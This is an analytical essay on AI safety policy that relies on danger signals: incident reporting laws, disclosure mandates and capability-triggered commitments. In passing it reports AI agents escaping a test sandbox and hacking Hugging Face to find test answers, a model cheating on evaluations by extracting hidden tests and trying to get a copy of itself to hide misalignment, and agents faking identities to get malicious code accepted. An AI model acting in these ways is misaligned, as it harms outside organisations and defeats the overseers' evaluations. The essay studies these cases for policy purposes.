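# Reliance on recognizable and attributable danger signals in AI safety policy

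## The steps between an AI danger and a policy response

AI safety policy consists of the laws, company commitments and public oversight meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it takes effect only after a danger signal, an observation that people take as evidence of a danger and that could prompt a response. Examples include a reported accident, a test result showing that a model can do something hazardous, and a company's disclosure that its controls failed. Supporters see waiting for such signals as the reasonable way to govern a technology that changes quickly and whose risks are disputed. Critics respond that some dangers may never take a form that anyone could report, and that even a visible failure helps little if investigators mistake its cause.

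One possible harm from AI is that an agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, breaks into a company's servers. Agents that OpenAI was testing did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Another possible harm is that professionals in some field come to rely on AI for part of their work and, over several years, lose the skill to do that part themselves. Which of these would set off an existing rule?

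Whether the break-in had to be reported depends on the jurisdiction. A California emergency-services official told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same event was reportable in Europe. The skill loss would probably not have to be reported in either place. By the definitions compared in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), both laws require reports of specific events, such as a death, and skills fade gradually.

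### Events, near misses and diffuse harm

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the definitions used by two of the best-known public collections. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only when harm occurred and "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

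The choice of which events to record determines which cases can be studied. In a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, AI agents invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that no harm followed only because the maintainer refused. A list of completed harms would omit this case. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework treats near misses as input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues find no comparable system in wide use for AI.

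Unlike a near miss, which happens at a particular time, diffuse harm falls on many people or builds up over a long time, so no single event shows it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists this among its limitations. Its method favours acute and legally visible events. Growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble rarely produce a discrete event to report, so the study's corpus probably under-counts them.

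How collectors find their cases adds to the problem. The OECD's monitor groups news articles about the same AI-related event into clusters, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. If no journalist has connected a harm to an event, there is no cluster to sort. Some articles about general patterns do get through the filter, but *A pragmatic classification framework* counts them among the entries that do not meet the definition of a discrete incident.

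Even when a collection of incidents includes a harm, it may not capture the harm's diffuse effects. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) sorts 1,901 incidents by the layer where the harm arose, which can be the system's own output, people's use of it, or wider systems such as labour markets and institutions. Coders assign each incident only to the earliest layer at which harm occurred. Over-reliance belongs to the layer of use, so a case of professional skill loss would be recorded as a problem between a user and a tool, even if most of the harm later fell on everyone who needs the profession.

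### Six steps, and what they lose

A policy that depends on danger signals works only if six things happen. The danger has to produce an observable event. Someone has to observe it, recognize it as dangerous, and identify who or what acted and why. Someone then has to report it to a person with the power to respond, and that person has to act.

For skill loss, the process fails at the first step because there is no event. The break-in is an event, but the people running the system may not notice it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Recognition is even harder when the signs are split among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model, since each may have a fragment that looks harmless by itself.

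Identification involves both actor attribution, which establishes which system or person performed the actions, and causal explanation, which establishes why. The explanation can remain unfinished long after investigators know the actor, and Lemieux and Abouzeid keep the evidence for the two separate throughout their analysis of the 2026 incidents. Attribution can also lag behind observation. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

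Suppose investigators establish that an agent copied files from another firm's server. The server's logs could look the same whether the cause was malfunction, misuse or misalignment. It was a malfunction, or bug, if the harm came from a fault in software, configuration or instructions, such as a wrong setting that pointed the agent at the wrong machine. It was misuse if a user intended the harm and used the system to cause it, for example by telling the agent to steal the files. *Whose Risks Count?* draws the boundary slightly differently, by the provider's intended purpose, so a system can work exactly as its maker planned and still count as misused once someone uses it to do harm. The case was misalignment if the system pursued aims or used means that its developers and users did not want, for example if the agent had an innocent assignment and broke in, despite its developer's restrictions,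 because that was a quick way to finish.

The right response to a danger depends on its cause. An engineer may need to correct a setting, a company to ban a user, or a developer to retrain a model or remove some of its permissions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which poisoned shared memory, a store of records that agents consult and someone has corrupted, looked like misalignment of the model. Operators who accept that diagnosis may retrain the model instead of quarantining the memory, leaving the corrupted records in place.

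As an illustration, if each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six succeed 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At 70% per step, the figure is 12% (0.7⁶). Even 90% is a demanding standard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. That figure covers only one step, in an industry with a well-established reporting regime.

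Simply multiplying the pass rates is misleading because the steps are not independent. A spectacular event is easier to notice and recognize, and harder to keep quiet, while a faint one tends to fail at every step. Suppose half of all dangers are conspicuous and pass each step 95% of the time, while the other half are obscure and pass each step 45% of the time. The average is still 70% per step, but 37% of dangers now get through the whole chain instead of 12%. About 99% of those come from the conspicuous half, and fewer than one in a hundred obscure dangers meets a response. An authority that judged its performance by the cases that reached it would not notice this failure.

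Steps can also fail together because one organisation controls several of them. When a developer tests an unreleased model internally, the same company observes, recognizes, explains and reports any danger, so reluctance to find trouble weakens all four steps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers have poor incentives to share some of their causal findings with outsiders.

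The steps can also come in the wrong order. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that US state laws make some reports conditional on contested findings, such as whether a model deceived its developer, that often nobody can settle without the information the report is meant to provide. But skipping a step sometimes does little harm. Hugging Face stopped its intruder without knowing who it was. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026), the EU's AI Office knew about a separate OpenAI incident, which a Commission spokesperson called "RubyGems", although the company had filed no formal report. People can contain an attack without knowing what caused it, but they usually need to know the cause to prevent the next one.

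### How sensitive an alarm should be

Recognizing a danger involves deciding how alarming an observation must be before it counts. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 signals in a year, of which 10 point to a real danger. It adopts a rule that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The rule flags 9 of the 10 real signals and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The staff therefore face about 59 alarms and will spend most of their time on false ones.

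Suppose a stricter rule wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless signals but catches only 60% of the real ones. It produces about 16 alarms, 6 of them real, which is a much better use of the staff's time. But it misses four real dangers, while the looser rule missed one. Statistics alone can't settle which rule is better, because that depends on how harmful a missed danger is compared with a wasted investigation.

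The number of false alarms an authority can tolerate also depends on what an alarm triggers. It can tolerate many if the result is a short report, but very few if the result is a halt to a company's research. Arnold and Llerena apply this to incident law, proposing light reporting duties for a wide range of events and more burdensome disclosures only for narrow categories.

Two complications make the choice harder for AI than the example suggests. First, the value of an alarm depends on how common real dangers are among the signals, and nobody knows this for the newer kinds of AI risk. If 100 of the 1,000 signals had been real, the looser rule would have raised about 135 alarms, 90 of them real, and would have seemed excellent. Second, the catch rate is unlikely to stay fixed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a high volume of alerts puts a growing burden on the people who must check them. A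 reviewer tired by dozens of false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

No threshold gives an acceptable trade-off for diffuse harm. This kind of rule judges each signal separately, and a harm made up of thousands of tiny losses may never produce a signal strong enough to cross a workable threshold. A threshold low enough to catch those losses would flag nearly everything.

### Three kinds of policy that wait for a signal

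Incident reporting requires or invites people to report an event to an authority or a shared database after it happens. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes, safety learning (working out how to prevent a recurrence) and accountability (holding someone responsible). They find that few systems achieve both, because a company that expects a fine is unlikely to report its mistakes voluntarily. Incident reporting is attractive because it draws on harm in actual use. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reviewed cases in the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Many cases involved single-purpose systems that a policy aimed at the most powerful models would not cover. But incident reporting depends on almost every step in the chain, starting with an event.

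A disclosure mandate requires a company to publish or hand over what it knows about its systems and safety practices, whether or not anything has gone wrong. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report before release that summarizes, among other things, the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of such models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists these summaries beside critical safety incidents. The statute thus combines disclosure with incident reporting.

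The reasoning behind the mandate starts from what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call an evidence dilemma, in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. Disclosure is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence without waiting for an accident, with companies reporting on their own practices and government bodies checking the claims. However, a company's report will not include a danger that nobody inside the company has tested for, and the law leaves companies a good deal of freedom in how they test. An analysis for a California Assembly committee observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures and simply required developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks.

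A trigger-based commitment obliges a company or an authority to act once someone observes a condition set in advance. One common form is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model shows a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. The signal is normally a test result, so it can arrive before any harm. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, until it had stronger security controls, because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

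Someone still has to judge whether the condition holds, usually the company that made the promise. Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in the model's safety report had been meant to clarify ambiguous language in the company's own framework.

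## The case for tying safeguards to capability thresholds

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the if-then commitment in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In his version, the developer must also delay the model's release or further development if the promised safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire.

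Karnofsky is not a neutral source. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later went to work for Anthropic on its commitments. But he also lists the weaknesses of tying safeguards to capability thresholds at some length, and few people have both designed such a commitment and had to carry one out.

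### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. He describes a college-educated person who lacks deep expertise and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

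The next step is to test the model. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon with its help, but they can give them laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute and compare their results with those of a group that lacks the model. This is slow and expensive, so most testers at the time of the primer gave the model questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are deliberately much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails is probably a long way from the tripwire, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous.

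Easy tests therefore stop being useful as models improve. Karnofsky proposes that developers prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. A model that passed might still add little real-world danger, but there would be no practical way left to show that. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

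A company can set its threshold for action somewhat below the tripwire, leaving a gap that Karnofsky calls a buffer. Because the tests are easier than the real task, passing them shows only that a model may be getting close to the tripwire, so the company acts when the capability seems near. A model that fails a test today may also pass it later with better prompting, further training or extra tools. To address this, Karnofsky proposes that experienced researchers try hard to get the best possible performance out of the model during testing.

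In this example, the company must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice out of the model, and it checks this by having a separate team try. It must also secure the model's weights so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal them. The weights are the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, and a thief who had them could undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky expects that in practice this would mean pausing further development once a model shows signs of nearing the tripwire.

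### What supporters gain by attaching a condition

Karnofsky restricts tripwires to dangers whose safeguards are expensive or slow to build, because a company can adopt a cheap safeguard as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. He also requires that the possible damage be very large, with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud probably fails this criterion, since banks would respond to the first cases by spending more on detection. Of his six candidate tripwires, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one persuasion and one the automation of AI research.

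The saving can be large, but it depends on the test. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, testing costs $5 million, and there is a 20% chance that this year's models have the dangerous capability. A conditional rule costs $5 million for testing plus an average of $20 million for the safeguard, which saves $75 million compared with always applying the safeguard.

If the test misses the capability one time in four, the average saving rises to $80 million, because the company sometimes skips a safeguard it needs. But each year there is also a 5% chance that a dangerous model has no safeguard. Assuming the safeguard always works, the conditional rule is then the better choice only if such a model would do less than $1.6 billion of damage on average. A 1.6% chance that the model causes a $100 billion catastrophe is enough to cancel the saving. If the test missed the capability only one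 time in a hundred, that chance would have to be about 38%. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument from cost depends largely on how good the tests are.

Supporters also expect agreement to be easier before the danger arrives. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argues that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off, or nonsense, have no reason to object, because if they are right, the commitment never requires any intervention. They would still have to accept the work of writing the plan and running the tests, but that is a small concession compared with a ban or a licence.

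The strongest practical claim is that a commitment forces companies to prepare early. Painter describes a company whose leaders see model development as essential to the business and security as optional. If those leaders have promised not to go past a certain capability without a certain level of security, unfinished security work could delay the next model, so they have a reason to hire for it now. Painter says he has seen this happen while advising companies. He doesn't compare them with firms that made no such promise, but the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic's experience with its own policy partly supports it.

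### Evidence-based policy and the evidence dilemma

A conditional rule also appeals to people who distrust AI legislation. During the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that heavy policy commitments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a reply by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, lists this argument alongside a venture capitalist's call to hold off on new rules until the marginal risks are known.

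Bommasani and colleagues asked for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, and for a "blueprint" that matches conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if it came about. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment and urged governments to set up the framework early. If legislators start only when a model crosses a threshold, and the law takes another 24 months, the rules may come too late.

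Whether a capability trigger counts as evidence-based depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If only observed harm counted, a rule that acts on a laboratory result would be speculative. The broader definition seems the only workable one for catastrophic risks, since waiting for observed harm would mean waiting for the harm that the policy is meant to prevent.

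Models gain capabilities quickly and sometimes unexpectedly, while research on their risks takes time, so policymakers working with incomplete evidence risk acting too early or too late. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) popularized the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem and describes early-warning schemes that could ease it. Some trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears. Others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, often through a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

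An if-then commitment eases the dilemma by separating the choice of safeguard from the decision about when to impose it. People can agree on the safeguard now, while little is at stake in discussing it, and impose it when a test shows it is needed. This works well if the test result is clear, but an unclear result puts the policymaker back in the dilemma when the stakes are highest.

### When the answer depends on the scoring

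A capability threshold can trigger safeguards before anyone is harmed, but only if people can interpret the test results. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length judged by how long a skilled person would need.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways. The last two columns of the table add a hypothetical trigger, set at 100 hours, to show when it would go off.

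| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Does the estimate pass 100 hours? | Does the top of the interval pass 100 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes | Yes |

The same model with the same behaviour would set off the trigger or not depending on whether exploiting a flaw in the test counts as success or failure. The right choice depends on the trigger's purpose. If the worry is that a model might break into computer systems, skill at finding flaws in the test is part of the danger, and counting it as failure hides it. If the worry is that a model could do months of honest research without help, a stolen answer is not evidence of that ability. A commitment that doesn't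 specify the scoring lets its author choose later, when a great deal of money may depend on the choice.

A more cautious rule, which triggers whenever the top of the interval passes the threshold, helps only partly. With a threshold of 30 hours, it triggers under all three methods, whereas a rule based on the estimate alone triggers under two. With a threshold of 100 hours, the result still depends on the method, because METR's standard method puts the top of the interval at 40 hours.

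METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR's standard method put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the newer Claude Mythos. METR judged that Sol did not reach the top threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed Sol below the next threshold down. METR's judgement may well be right, but METR reached it by weighing several kinds of evidence, some of it from OpenAI, and the measurement designed for the purpose did not settle the matter.

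The reading was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that they have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

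### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Because test results can be unclear, developers now add safeguards when they can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, even if they can't show that the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

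Anthropic put ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, into effect in May 2025. The level requires strong measures against misuse and enough security to stop attackers without a state's resources from stealing the model's weights. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post in which Karnofsky gives his own views rather than Anthropic's, the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort, including a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

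OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before release for a system at its High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level above it, according to the rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused some of its internal work on the model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

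In the Astra case, treating doubt as a trigger for safeguards worked as supporters of thresholds had promised, adding about three and a half weeks of protection before the company settled the question. In the Anthropic case, the doubt remains, and the company is still paying for safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary.

Doubt is also likely to become more common. In his 2025 talk, Painter described a METR project that gave models research tasks designed to take a skilled person eight hours. The models did roughly as well as people did in their first two hours. If testers spend months writing hard tasks and models soon master them, it gets harder to argue that a model is safe because it fails such tasks. Painter suggested that companies might need other triggers, such as how people use a model or what incident reports show. But that evidence would arrive later than laboratory test results,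 sometimes after the harm.

### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, says the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause development or release unilaterally whenever that was necessary to keep risks low. The older safeguards remain as recommendations for the whole industry. The company now commits to publishing Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are, and a Roadmap of safety goals. Neither commits Anthropic to stopping work if it misses a goal.

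His first reason is that Anthropic could not have built the next safeguards in time. The old policy implied that, at higher capability levels, the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He believes that some competitors not far behind would have treated a pause as an opportunity.

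He also expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone," where they can't show that a risk is low and can't convince others that it is high. A company that stopped work there would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. This explains why the "cannot rule out" standard worked for ASL-3 but would not have supported a pause. Doubt is a good enough reason for a filter that blocks some conversations about weapons, but few people outside the company would accept it as a reason to give up the lead in AI.

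The effect on the tests should worry supporters most. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in thinking so. Harsher consequences for crossing a threshold give any company more reason to read an ambiguous test as negative, and the company usually runs the test itself.

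Karnofsky still counts the ASL-3 commitment as a partial success. Making models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, required work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would have made less progress without the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He concludes that a public goal motivates a company most when it is ambitious but achievable. The new Roadmap follows that principle, although he admits that the policy does not force Anthropic, or any company that copies it, to write a good one.

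Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises alone would probably not keep risks low. A law that bound every developer would remove the worry about competitors. But removing the pressure on whoever interprets the test results would also require someone other than the developer to run the test or at least check it.

### Have earlier triggers already gone off?

Some critics argue that if people had listed in 2020 the conditions under which AI companies should pause, the list might well have included a model that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Models have since done things that at least look like this, so these critics think companies should pause now, as if they had promised to.

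The critics have a point about the facts. METR observed Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A trigger worded as "appears deceptive" would certainly have gone off.

It is less clear that such a trigger would have been a good one. Anyone who writes a 2020 list today knows which events have since happened, and will tend to leave out conditions that haven't been met. Deception in general would also fail Karnofsky's criteria, because it isn't tied to a specific threat or an estimate of damage. METR took Sol's misbehaviour as a reassuring sign, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that stopped work only when misbehaviour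 appeared could therefore stop the less worrying model and let work on the more worrying one continue.

The promises companies actually made are a fairer test. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place after their trigger was met. When it withdrew its implied promise to pause, it had not yet declared any model to be at the levels where a pause was likely. OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Astra came out under a later rule, which requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk and so leaves more to the company's judgement. The older rule might also have allowed the release, depending on how Astra scored with its safeguards in place.

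Apart from the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex, there is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI ignored a trigger that had been met. The weaker part of their policies was what they promised to do in response. Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment while it was still hypothetical, and OpenAI reworded its own before a model reached the top level.

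## The case for incident reporting and disclosure laws

People can report failures that nobody predicted, whereas a capability threshold covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit software flaws inside a sealed environment, and learned that they could get out and break into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

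### What a report can prevent

One company's disclosure can lead another to find a similar fault. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, the break-in apparently prompted Anthropic to review more than 140,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' live systems, because a configuration error had left supposedly secure test environments connected to the internet.

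OpenAI's public disclosure was voluntary, so this example supports openness more directly than it supports a legal duty. A duty matters most for failures a company would rather not disclose. Euractiv reported that independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. If the researchers are right and OpenAI noticed at the time, a prompt report would have reached regulators about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI may not have noticed, and a reporting duty does not help with an event the company has missed.

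Arnold and Llerena argue that real incidents can also settle disagreements about facts and policy. This is an advantage over test results such as METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how METR scored cheating. Whether an agent entered another company's servers doesn't depend on a scoring method, although people may still disagree about why it did.

Older industries offer some evidence that reporting improves safety. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a paper for a British think tank, points to aviation and medicine, where authorities routinely collect and investigate incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. Mining injuries are much easier to define and count than AI failures, so the effect may not carry over fully. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*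 (2024) argues that regular reporting also makes it normal for organisations to admit mistakes and share what they learned.

Reporting is also easy. Current state laws require little more than the date of the event and a short summary. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for reporting, but legislators have set it high.

### What has to have happened

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

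- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out.

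The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists the risks the law covers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes that an AI system commits by itself, and systems that evade human control. So if a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. The developer would probably not have to report a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody either, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

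A developer has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied reporting to the death or serious injury of 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced this with California's definition but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition.

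The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One injured person or one unlawful decision can be enough. But an agent that shut down a power station for an afternoon might not meet the infrastructure condition, because the disruption was reversible.

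Article 73 of the Act also requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days of learning about the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible infrastructure failure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The provider therefore can't wait until it has finished its investigation to report, which answers part of Arnold and Llerena's objection that US state laws require the findings before the report.

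However, Article 73 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in critical infrastructure. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 should apply to few systems or none.

The start date did not change for a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market by then, according to Arab48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The European Commission gained the power to enforce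 them, including by fines, on 2 August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, and its Safety and Security chapter defines "without undue delay" more precisely. Signatories commit to the same 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines as Article 73, and to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its weights, within five days.

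The OECD's definition is the broadest. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm, including harm to communities and violations of labour or intellectual property rights. But it is meant as a shared definition for governments and researchers, and nobody has to report incidents under it.

| Rule | What must have happened | Deadline | Status in November 2026 |
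|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury after weight theft or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception that materially raises such a risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, irreversible infrastructure disruption, breach of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | High-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
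| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Same as for high-risk systems | "Without undue delay" | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Same, plus a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary |
| OECD | Any of a wider range of harms | None | Not a legal duty |

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that it lost control of a model and that someone died as a result, but that there is no further danger. It would have until 4 March to tell New York, until 11 March to tell the AI Office if it had signed the Code, and until 16 March to tell California.

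### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

California's answer was no. Arnold and Llerena's analysis, published in July before the state's position became public in September, shows how the law's wording can lead to that answer. Nobody was physically injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three kinds of event that require harm did not apply. The remaining kind was deception, which has three parts.

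The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they may instead have been using every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The second part, that the deception happened outside a test designed to bring it out, was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The third part, on catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking does add to that risk, but so do most improvements in capability, and this break-in was far from causing mass casualties.

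All three parts must hold. If a lawyer put their probabilities at 60%, 80% and 30% and treated them as independent, the probability of a duty to report would be about 14%. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one.

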